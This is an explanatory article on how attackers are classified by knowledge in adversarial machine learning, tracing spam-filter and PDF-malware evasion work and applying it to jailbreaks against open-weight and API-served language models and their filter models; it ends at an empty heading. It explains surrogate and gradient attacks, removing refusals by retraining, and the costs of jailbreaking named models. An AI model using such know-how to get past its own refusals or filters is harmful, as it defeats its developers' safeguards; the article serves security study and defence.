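# Attacker knowledge models from perfect knowledge to black-box, applied to API-served and open-weight language models

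## Evasion attacks and how language models are served

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Researchers classify attackers partly by what they know. In the strongest version, a white-box attacker has perfect knowledge of the target system. A black-box attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the system, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Researchers developed this classification in the 2000s for attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors. They now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models differ from spam filters in what they output and how people access them.

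### Classifiers and evasion

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter classifies email as spam or legitimate using features, which are measurable properties of the message. In the simplest design, each feature represents one word and is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained filters with just under 290,000 features on 500,000 Hotmail messages.

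A linear filter gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the score exceeds a threshold T, the filter marks the message as spam. In a naive Bayes filter, the standard kind in the early 2000s, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, ignoring what the word's absence contributes. If "prize" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its weight is ln(10), or about 2.3. If "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, its weight is ln(0.2), or about −1.6.

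A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it puts in one class from those it puts in the other. For a linear spam filter, the boundary lies where the score equals the threshold T. Lowering T blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, and raising T lets more of both through.

Now let T be 2. A message whose only telling word is "prize" scores 2.3, and the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting" at the bottom, the score falls to 0.7, and the message arrives with its sales pitch unchanged. In an evasion attack like this one, the attacker leaves the classifier as it is and changes the input until it crosses the boundary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion, which happens once a model is in use, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how real spammers misspelt bad words and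 added good ones. When filters adapted, the spammers moved the text into images.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out how much damage such changes could do by modeling spam filtering as a game. Every change to a message has a cost, and every spam message that gets through earns the spammer a fixed gain. The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than the gain. One of the test collections held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

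Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. It estimates the chance that each incoming message is an ordinary spam message that someone disguised with the least effort. This filter missed 93 spam messages when the attacker added words, one fewer than the original filter missed without an attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It was less effective against the synonym attack, missing 164 spam messages.

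Both the attack and the recovery assume complete information. The spammer knows every weight in the filter, and the filter's designer knows what each change costs the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice. Their experiments also suggest that such knowledge goes out of date. When the two sides took turns over many rounds, the contest could fail to reach a stable outcome. Words the spammer had added came to count as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they became useful again.

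### Goal, knowledge, capability and resources

The spammer in that game differs from a real one in more than knowledge, and it helps to separate the differences. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, model an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Resources are a useful fourth category.

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. One spammer wants as much of a mass mailing as possible to arrive, while another wants a single email to reach a single person. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target before and during the attack. A spammer might know the weight of every word, or only that the filter counts words. Capability is what the attacker can do to the data. A spammer can rewrite the body of a message, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the spammer cannot control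 the information that mail relays add to it. Resources are what the attacker can use, such as money, computing time, or the number of trial emails that can go through a test account before the provider closes it.

An experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows why the headings need to stay separate. They gave a spammer perfect knowledge of several linear filters throughout and varied only how many words per message the spammer could insert or obfuscate. With no changes allowed, the filters performed as designed. Once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test passed as legitimate.

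Queries, meaning inputs sent to the target and the answers received, are hard to place in a single category. Biggio and colleagues count a classifier's feedback as part of the attacker's knowledge, whereas NIST lists query access as a capability. The least confusing approach is to treat permission to send queries as a capability, the number the attacker can send as a resource, and what the answers reveal as knowledge.

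### Tokens, refusals and filters

A language model also computes scores, but over far more than two options. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, typically with billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. It uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token that add up to 1. After "The meeting starts at", the token "noon" might get a probability of 0.2 and "purple" a probability close to 0. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

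Because of this randomness, a language model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so an attack has a success rate even when its input never changes.

After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful material. Developers therefore add refusal training, a further round of training on requests and preferred responses, which makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help building a weapon. The effect of this training is stored in the model's parameters.

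Many providers also put filter models around the main model. A filter model is a separate classifier that decides whether to let a request or response through, much like a spam filter. A provider can add one without retraining the main model. Anthropic added a new filter when it brought its model Claude Fable 5 back into service in mid-2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the filter blocks one known attack technique in over 99% of cases. Because the developer already knew that technique, the figure doesn't show how well the filter would stop an attacker who designs around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, blocking safeguards, and monitoring.

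A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In the simplest case, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls a direct attack, the user is the attacker and types the input. In an indirect attack, the malicious text reaches the model through external content, such as a web page.

According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of one input-filter defence, a jailbreak must get past the filter while keeping enough of the harmful request for the model to act on it. Dalvi's spammer faced the same constraint, since an email disguised beyond recognition sells nothing. Jailbreaks resemble evasion less closely in how their success is measured. A spam filter returns one of two labels, so anyone can count how many messages got through, whereas a language model returns text, and a person or another program has to judge whether it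 is the forbidden content or a vague and useless imitation. NIST's taxonomy separates the two, placing evasion under predictive systems and direct prompting attacks under generative ones.

### Open-weight and API-served models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are well-known families. An API-served model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only by sending requests, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work this way. A person running an open-weight model at home and a customer of a filtered service see very different things:

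| | Open-weight model at home | API-served model behind filters |
|---|---|---|
| Response text | Visible | Visible, unless a filter withholds it |
| Token probabilities | Visible for the whole vocabulary | Visible only where the provider returns them |
| Parameters and gradients | Visible | Hidden |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) | The user writes it | Hidden |
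| Filter models | None, unless the user installs one | Hidden, apart from their effects |
| Training data | Usually unpublished | Hidden |

Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if each part of the input, or each parameter, changed slightly. An attacker who can compute them can work out which change to a prompt is likely to help, much as a spammer who has a filter's weights can look up the best word to add.

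The right-hand column is close to the list in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests served models and assumes no access to weights, training data, filter implementations, system prompts or hidden configuration. Token probabilities are the item most likely to vary between services. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) treats an attacker who sees them, but not the parameters, as grey-box. The customer of a filtered service also sees only the final outcome, so they may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

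Two recent papers define a white-box attacker differently, and neither definition fully fits someone running an open-weight model at home. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) assumes the attacker can access the training data and alter any component. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) assumes the attacker has the parameters, gradients and architecture but can't access the training data or retrain the model. The second definition is closer to ordinary practice on training data, because most developers of open-weight models release the parameters but not the data. The first is more realistic about retraining, because someone who has the parameters can train the model to stop refusing and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

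The same freedom lets an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine remove any filters around it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* recommends filters before and after the model for open models as well as commercial services. That makes sense when a company runs an open-weight model for its customers.

### From full information to degrees of knowledge

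Many researchers date evasion attacks to 2014, when work on image recognition showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool a neural network, but Biggio and Roli trace them to work on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues ten years earlier. That work assumed a fully informed spammer. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption "unrealistic" and studied a spammer who learns about the filter by sending it test messages. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, pointed out that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, while one who has no idea what type of boundary the system uses may have to probe the whole space of inputs. Huang and colleagues later described degrees of information about the algorithm, the features and the data. By 2014 Biggio and colleagues had divided the attacker's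 knowledge into components that a designer sets one by one before testing a system. NIST still uses knowledge as one of the dimensions by which it classifies attacks on predictive systems.

Classifying attackers by what they know should help a defender predict how hard an attack will be and how often it will work. That link is less certain for served language models, because attackers with the same label can have very different abilities. The black-box attacker in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sends a single prompt, while the one in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* can revise prompts repeatedly in response to the answers and practise on other models first. Targets under one label vary as well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compared what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical,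 biological or cyber attacks. Under identical test conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

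## The four components of attacker knowledge

White-box, grey-box and black-box are short names for lists of what an attacker knows. Biggio and Roli write the list out as a tuple, an ordered set of entries, with one entry for each component of the target:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, which for a spam filter is the emails, labelled as spam or legitimate, from which it learned. X is the feature set, such as the list of words the filter looks for. The third component, f, is the learning algorithm, such as naive Bayes, together with the objective that training minimizes. The last, w, includes the parameters that training produced, such as the weight of each word, and any settings the designer fixed beforehand.

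A hat marks a component that the attacker knows only in part and has to estimate. D̂ is a set of emails that the attacker collected to resemble the filter's training data, and ŵ is the set of weights that the attacker gets by training on D̂.

### The four standard cases

Biggio and Roli name four combinations:

- Perfect knowledge, or white-box: θ = (D, X, f, w). The attacker has everything. Few real attackers do, but a test under this assumption gives an upper bound on how far the target's performance can fall.
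- Limited knowledge with surrogate data: θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The spammer knows that the filter is a naive Bayes filter and which words it counts, but has neither its emails nor its weights. The spammer collects similar emails, trains a filter of the same kind on them, and attacks that surrogate model in place of the target.
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner: θ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The spammer doesn't know what kind of algorithm the filter uses and has to pick one. This case also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to attack directly.
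- Zero knowledge, or black-box: θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). Every entry has a hat and none is blank, because the attacker always knows at least what task the system performs. The attacker may train a surrogate here too, or work from the target's answers alone.

Biggio and Roli treat both limited-knowledge cases as grey-box. In either case, an attacker who can query the target can also label the collected emails with the target's decisions, so the surrogate learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

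Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, show where the hat enters an attack. Let g(x) be the score a classifier gives to input x, with positive scores meaning malicious and negative scores meaning legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and solves

minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

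where d measures how far the altered input has moved from the original and d_max is the largest change the attacker can afford. An attacker with limited knowledge can't compute g. They minimize ĝ, the score of the surrogate, and hope that the result also has a low g. Pushing the score as low as possible, instead of stopping just past the boundary, also protects the attacker against a defender who adjusts the threshold slightly.

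The perfect-knowledge attacker in that paper knows the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model. The definition leaves out the training data D. The attack as written above doesn't need D, because after training the data affect g only through w. Biggio and Roli's later definition includes D. The difference hardly mattered for spam filters, but it matters for open-weight language models because their developers usually publish w without D.

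The entries also depend on one another. Training produces w from D, X and f, so an attacker who has those three can often reproduce w. But an attacker who has the weights generally can't rebuild the whole training set from them.

### How the list took shape

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences training, whether the attack targets particular inputs or any that work, and whether it lets harmful inputs through or makes the system unusable by causing errors of every kind. They discussed attacker knowledge separately, under secrecy. They assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, and doubted that keeping the training data secret would help a defender much, because anyone familiar with the problem can guess some of what is in it. They thought keeping the features secret was realistic for systems with few deployments.

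They also saw a drawback in many organizations sharing one detector. Anyone with access to a public detector can test intrusions on it in advance, find one that it misses, and be confident that every other installation will miss it too. People who download an open-weight language model can prepare attacks on other installations of that model in the same way.

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues moved knowledge into the description of the attacker. They kept the three axes and listed knowledge as an assumption under the attacker's capabilities. Their attacker knows the training algorithm and in many cases some or all of the training data, which it might get, for example, by eavesdropping on the network traffic from which an intrusion detector learns. When unsure, they preferred to overestimate the attacker.

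In 2011, Huang and colleagues divided attacker knowledge into the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They invoked Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. But they also warned that it may be too pessimistic to always plan for an attacker who knows all three components and can reconstruct the classifier exactly. They thought the data was the most reasonable component to treat as secret, since many organizations already protect user data for other reasons. Even when the features are secret, attackers can often approximate them with simpler ones.

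Their two case studies, both of poisoning attacks, varied how much the attacker knew. Against SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, an attacker who knew only the victim's language sent emails containing an entire dictionary, so that the filter came to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked legitimate mail. An attacker who knew which words people commonly use in email could do at least as much damage with a shorter list. An attacker who knew part of a particular email could get that email blocked.

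The other target was a detector of abnormal network traffic. Huang and colleagues compared an attacker who added traffic at random, one who could see the traffic on a single link, and one who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but they included the third case to find the limits of the attack. When the attacker who saw one link increased average traffic by 10%, the share of later attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

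By 2014, Biggio and colleagues listed five components of attacker knowledge: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm (with the kind of decision function it produces), the trained parameters, and the feedback available from the classifier. Huang and colleagues had not listed the last two. Listing the parameters separately lets a designer describe an attacker who stole or downloaded a finished model without seeing its training data.

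Biggio and Roli's 2018 tuple no longer includes feedback, although they discuss how the attacker may use it to label data or refine a surrogate. Two attackers can therefore have the same tuple even if one receives a precise score for every input and the other learns only whether the input got through.

### The attack on PDFrate

Most successful attacks published before 2014 assumed that the attacker knew the whole model. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested how well an attacker who knew less could evade PDFrate, an online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious.

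PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". The version that Šrndić and Laskov attacked was trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files, all available to researchers. It used 202 features, such as the number of fonts in a file and the length of the author's name. PDFrate's makers had publicly described only 135 of them.

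Šrndić and Laskov named each scenario after what the attacker knew well: F for the features, T for the training set and C for the classifier. All four scenarios they tested included F:

- In scenario F, the attacker collected other PDF files and trained a support vector machine on them, which is a different kind of classifier from a random forest. In Biggio and Roli's terms this is the surrogate-learner case.
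- In scenario FC, the attacker trained a random forest with PDFrate's own settings, but on the substitute files. This is the surrogate-data case.
- In scenario FT, the attacker trained a support vector machine on PDFrate's real training files. None of the four standard cases covers this combination.
- In scenario FTC, the attacker trained a random forest on the real files. This comes close to perfect knowledge, although the attacker rebuilt the model and did not have the original parameters.

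Šrndić and Laskov had incomplete knowledge even of the features. They could compute the 135 published features but could directly change only 68 of them, and could only increase 33 of those 68. They changed these features by adding content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored, so the malicious part of the file kept working.

They used two attacks. The mimicry attack changed a malicious file to match as many of a harmless file's feature values as possible. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against the attacker's surrogate classifier. The gradient attack lowered the surrogate's score step by step while keeping the file similar to known harmless ones. It needs a score that changes smoothly with the features, but a random forest's score moves in jumps, so they used this attack only in the scenarios with a support vector machine. In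 every scenario, they prepared the files offline and sent PDFrate only the finished versions.

The test used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training set, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attack, 97 of them scored 100%. When the attacker knew only the features, the gradient attack lowered the median score to about 33%, and mimicry lowered it to about 42%. With the real training data, the gradient attack lowered it to about 29%. Mimicry lowered it to 37% when the attacker knew the features and the classifier, and to 28% when the attacker knew all three components. If PDFrate had blocked every file scoring above 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every test except mimicry with features alone.

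The features-only attacker achieved most of the effect, and also knowing the training data and classifier lowered the best median by only about five more points. Knowing the classifier could even lead to a weaker attack. The attacker in scenario FC, who used a random forest, did worse than the less informed attacker in scenario F, who used a support vector machine, because the gradient attack worked only on the support vector machine. An attacker who knows the algorithm may therefore have good reason to attack a different kind of surrogate, as Biggio and Roli's surrogate-learner case allows.

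The training data also helped the attacker predict the result. With substitute files, the attacker's random forest gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate's was 37%. With the real training files, the random forest's median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. Accurate predictions are useful to an attacker who sends only finished files, because the attacker gets no feedback from the target before then.

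Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributed most, followed by knowledge of the training data and then of the classifier type. Their measurements give some support for ranking data above classifier type, but don't directly support ranking features first, because no attacker in the experiment lacked knowledge of them. They left out scenarios without that knowledge because they knew of no technique for handling them. Their results show that knowing the features was nearly sufficient, but not how much an attacker would lose without knowing them.

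### What happens when the features are secret

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, tested attackers who lacked some of the features. They had noticed that researchers used "black-box" inconsistently, in one paper for an attacker who knew the full feature representation and in another for one who saw only the raw data. They also pointed out that most experiments hid the algorithm, although security companies tend to hide their features more than their algorithms.

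The FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Instances are the training examples available to the attacker, so the first three dimensions correspond roughly to the feature set X, the learning algorithm f and the training data D. Trained parameters come under the algorithm dimension. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify, as distinct from those the attacker knows, so it describes a capability rather than knowledge.

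One experiment used an existing evasion attack on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. Suciu and colleagues then limited one dimension at a time:

| What the attacker lacked | Success against the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| The outer pixels of every image | 3% to 7% |
| The network's exact design | 10% to 20% |
| Some or all of the original training images | 18% to 19% |

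The attackers would have had trouble noticing the failures because the same attacks appeared to succeed between 67% and 99% of the time on their own surrogates. Success also depended on leverage. An attacker with full knowledge who could change only 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time, while one who could change 62% did as well as an attacker with no restriction.

The other target was Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear classifier with 545,333 features. Suciu and colleagues used their own poisoning attack to try to make the detector accept a particular malicious app. The attack succeeded in 50% of cases with full knowledge, and in 33% to 35% when the attacker used a different training method or different settings from the detector's. With incomplete or substitute training data, it succeeded in 21% to 29% of cases. It succeeded in 12% when the attacker knew 60% of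 the features, and in 3% when the attacker knew 20% of them.

These results support Šrndić and Laskov's ranking, although they come from other systems and partly from another type of attack. They don't show that keeping features secret always helps the defender. When Suciu and colleagues used their poisoning attack on a neural network that classifies photographs, hiding the edges of the images made little difference. The attack succeeded in 63% or 71% of cases, depending on how much they hid, compared with 70% under full knowledge. The case for secret features is strongest for detectors like Drebin and PDFrate, whose designers chose the features by hand.

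### The components of a language model

All four entries have counterparts in a language model, but some of them mean something quite different there.

The training data, D, consist of the text used for the model's initial training (pretraining data) and the requests, preferred responses and ratings used for refusal training and other later adjustments (post-training data). The post-training data are probably more useful to someone planning a jailbreak, because they contain examples of what the developer wanted the model to refuse. An attacker can estimate both, since much pretraining text comes from the public web and researchers have published many collections of harmful requests with suitable refusals.

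The feature set, X, changes the most. PDFrate's makers chose 202 properties of a file and kept a third of them secret. The developer of a language model makes few such choices. The model reads text, and during training it forms whatever internal features it uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Those features are stored in its weights, so X includes only the text, the tokenizer, and the chat format, which marks where the standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies begin and end. Biggio and Roli make a similar point about image recognition, where every attacker knows that the input features are pixels.

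Language models are at a disadvantage compared with older detectors because the component whose secrecy did most to protect Drebin is largely public in a language model. Attackers can also write almost anything in a prompt, whereas Šrndić and Laskov could directly alter only a third of PDFrate's features.

The learning algorithm, f, covers the architecture and the training procedure. In current language models, the architecture is nearly always some version of the transformer, a type of neural network. Biggio and Roli count the training objective as part of f, so f also includes the alignment method, the procedure that turns post-training data into behavior. One common method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more of the responses that people or other models rate highly. Knowing the method is of limited use to an attacker, because two developers can apply the same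 method to different data and get models that refuse different things.

The parameters, w, are the model's weights. An attacker can estimate a spam filter's weights by training a similar filter on a home computer. Training a substitute for a leading language model would take far more computing power and data than almost any attacker has, so in practice the attacker uses an existing open-weight model as the surrogate. Biggio and Roli's notation would still show the surrogate's weights as ŵ, but they are not an estimate of the target's weights in any ordinary sense, since the two models may differ in size and architecture. The attacker relies only on the two models responding to a prompt in similar ways.

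### What the tuple leaves out

The tuple suits a system whose answer depends only on the input once training is over:

y = f(x; w)

Here f means the trained classifier. A served language model has more inputs than that, and its answer is partly random. In simplified form:

y ~ p(y | s, x; w, τ)

The symbol ~ means that the software draws the response y at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. The user's prompt is x, s is the system prompt, and τ stands for the sampling settings. Filters may then stop x before it reaches the model, or y before it reaches the user. Several things that affect the result therefore have no entry in the tuple:

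- The system prompt is part of the model's input. In the terms of the FAIL model, a hidden one is a feature that the attacker can neither read nor write.
- Each filter model has its own training data, features, algorithm and parameters, so an attacker's knowledge of a filtered service takes several tuples to describe.
- Sampling settings control how random the choice of each token is, and so whether a failed prompt is worth repeating.
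- Tools, such as web search, bring new text into the conversation while the model is working. The response can then depend on pages that the attacker has never seen, or on a page that the attacker wrote.
- Hidden reasoning is text that many recent models produce before they answer and that providers often withhold or summarize. An attacker who could read it might find out why a request failed. It is closest to feedback, the item that Biggio and colleagues listed in 2014 and the tuple omits.

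A provider can change most of these things without retraining the model, so an attacker's knowledge of them can go out of date quickly. Šrndić and Laskov had a mild version of this problem with PDFrate. They did not control the service and could not guarantee that it stayed the same between experiments, so they chose a version whose training data appeared to be fixed and ran the attacks within one week. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have this problem, because their copy doesn't change.

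The following table applies the tuple to three targets and adds two columns for parts the tuple leaves out. "Known" means the attacker has the component itself, "estimated" means the attacker can find or build a useful substitute, and "unknown" means the attacker has neither the component nor a way to get such a substitute. The entries for the served models apply when the provider writes the system prompt and keeps the weights private.

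| Target | D: training data | X: text, tokenizer, chat format | f: architecture, alignment method | w: weights | System prompt | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight model | Estimated | Known | Architecture known, alignment method estimated | Known | Known | None |
| API-served model | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| API-served model behind filters | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

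An attacker who has downloaded a model has something close to (D̂, X, f, w), which doesn't match any of the four standard cases. Biggio and Roli's perfect-knowledge attacker would also have D, while the 2013 definition requires only X, f and w. The missing training data make little difference to a jailbreak, since the attacker can run the model and see exactly how it processes any prompt. They would matter more to an attacker trying to poison the next version's training.

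For the served models, X counts as estimated because the attacker knows the text they typed but may have to guess how the provider's software formats it. Some providers publish their tokenizers, which leaves less to guess. Marking w as unknown is stricter than Biggio and Roli's notation, in which a hat can mean anything from a close approximation to little more than a guess. They would write both served models as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), the zero-knowledge case.

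Customers with a developer account can often write the system prompt and choose some of the sampling settings. They know and control more than someone using the provider's chat page, but both have the same tuple. The two served models in the table also have the same marks for D, X, f and w. A security test that recorded only those four components would describe the attacker identically for both models, even if the filters stopped every attack that worked without them.

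## Perfect knowledge

### The worst-case argument

The argument for testing a system against a fully informed attacker has three steps. In this argument, a strategy is a rule for choosing what to try next, based on what the attacker knows and has seen so far.

1. An attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge. Any strategy open to a less informed attacker is therefore also open to a better informed one with the same goal, capability and resources.
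2. The best strategy in a set is at least as good as the best strategy in any part of that set.
3. The best possible attack therefore never gets weaker as knowledge grows, and it is strongest under perfect knowledge.

In symbols, let A(θ) be the strategies open to an attacker with knowledge θ, and let s(a) be the success rate of strategy a. Then

max s(a) over A(θ) ≤ max s(a) over A(θ_PK)

where θ_PK is perfect knowledge. A defender who knew the right-hand side would have a ceiling on the damage from every less informed attacker, and would not have to guess what any of them might find out. The ceiling applies only if goal, capability and resources stay the same. A spammer who knows every weight but can change one word may do worse than a spammer who knows none and can change fifty.

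The ceiling is hard to measure. Nobody can try every strategy, so a test runs one or more known algorithms, and the result can fall anywhere below the ceiling. Suppose the best white-box strategy against a model would succeed 90% of the time, the tester's algorithm succeeds 20% of the time, and a customer with no inside knowledge finds a method that succeeds 50% of the time. These numbers are consistent with the argument, but a defender who took 20% as the ceiling would be badly wrong. Similarly, in the PDFrate experiment, the features-only attacker beat one who knew more. The better informed attacker could have copied the other's method, but the experiment didn't include that option.

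Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply the argument to language models. They measure robustness, the share of attacks that a system resists, so an upper bound on damage corresponds to a lower bound on robustness. The robustness measured in a white-box test is an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, because the test may have missed some attacks. They also treat it as a cautious lower bound on robustness against less informed attackers, which holds only if the test found attacks at least as good as the ones those attackers would find. The same condition applies to what Biggio and Roli call "empirical upper bounds" on the damage.

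Biggio and Roli also describe a case in which a weak test misled its designers. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own PDF malware detector, which used a nonlinear classifier. Their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinear transformation was hiding the features from the attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure didn't show whether attacks designed for nonlinear ones would also fail.

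### Following the gradient

The 2013 evasion attack by Biggio and colleagues was designed for nonlinear classifiers. It minimizes the classifier's score g(x) within the distance limit d_max. The gradient of g, written ∇g, points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the attacker repeatedly takes a small step of size t in the opposite direction:

x_new = x_old − t∇g(x_old)

The attacker scales the gradient to length 1 before each step. If a step takes the input beyond d_max, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

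For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every input. The spammer who looks up the best word to add is already following the gradient. For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient changes from one input to another, so the attacker has to recompute it after every step.

Following the gradient can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data. The classifier had no examples there to learn from, so its score may stop falling before the input crosses the boundary. A surrogate's score is also least reliable in such regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples:

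F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate set by h. The attacker chooses λ, the weight on this resemblance, and setting λ = 0 gives the original objective.

The formula assumes that features can change by any amount, but the detector in the main experiment counted keywords in the structure of PDF files, and these counts are always whole numbers. For such discrete features, the attacker considers neighboring inputs, such as the same file with one more keyword. There are many neighbors, so instead of calculating F for each one, the attacker uses the gradient to choose the neighbor whose change best matches the desired direction, provided that it also lowers F.

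Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and split them into training and test sets of 500 files each, repeating the split five times. Each detector used about 100 keywords as features and was set to block 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but couldn't remove any, since removing content might break the file. The attacker with perfect knowledge used the trained detector itself. The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled with the target detector's decisions.

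With perfect knowledge and λ = 0, the attacker almost always evaded a linear support vector machine after adding only 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker with limited knowledge, whose surrogate training set was one-fifth the size of the target's, did only slightly worse. A nonlinear support vector machine took more added keywords to evade, and a neural network seemed much more robust than either.

The neural network appeared robust largely because its gradient was small. Its output p lies between 0 and 1, and its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). If the network rates a file as 99.9% likely to be malicious, this factor is about 0.001, so changing the input barely changes the output. For most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added the resemblance term, the attacker had a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and evasion became much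 more frequent at both levels of knowledge. The same term made the attack on the linear classifier less efficient because the attacker took a less direct path.

### When a gradient attack fails

Flat gradients later became a common reason for overestimating defenses of image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of each had claimed that it resisted white-box attacks, but had not proved it mathematically. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense left the attacker without a useful gradient. They identified three types:

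- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defense rounds its input, so that small changes have no effect until the value suddenly jumps. The attacker runs the defense as it is, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defense makes random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
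- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because the defense passes the input through a network many times. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid computing a gradient through all the repetitions.

These methods broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Each attack stayed within the limits that the defense's designers had set on the attacker's knowledge and on changes to the image, so only the algorithm was new.

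One of the defenses, thermometer coding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the markings on a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. But attack images prepared on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. By the worst-case argument, a white-box attacker could have used those same images, so the designers' attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced the coding's jumps with a smooth approximation and lowered accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding thermometer coding had made the classifier easier to attack.

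They list other warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Random guessing may find successful inputs that the gradient attack misses, or success may stay below 100% even when the attacker can change the image without limit. Passing these checks does not prove robustness either, because the defender would have to show that no attack works. Even so, a failed attack is better evidence after a serious effort. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for the other two defenses, both of which relied on adversarial training.

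### From pixels to tokens

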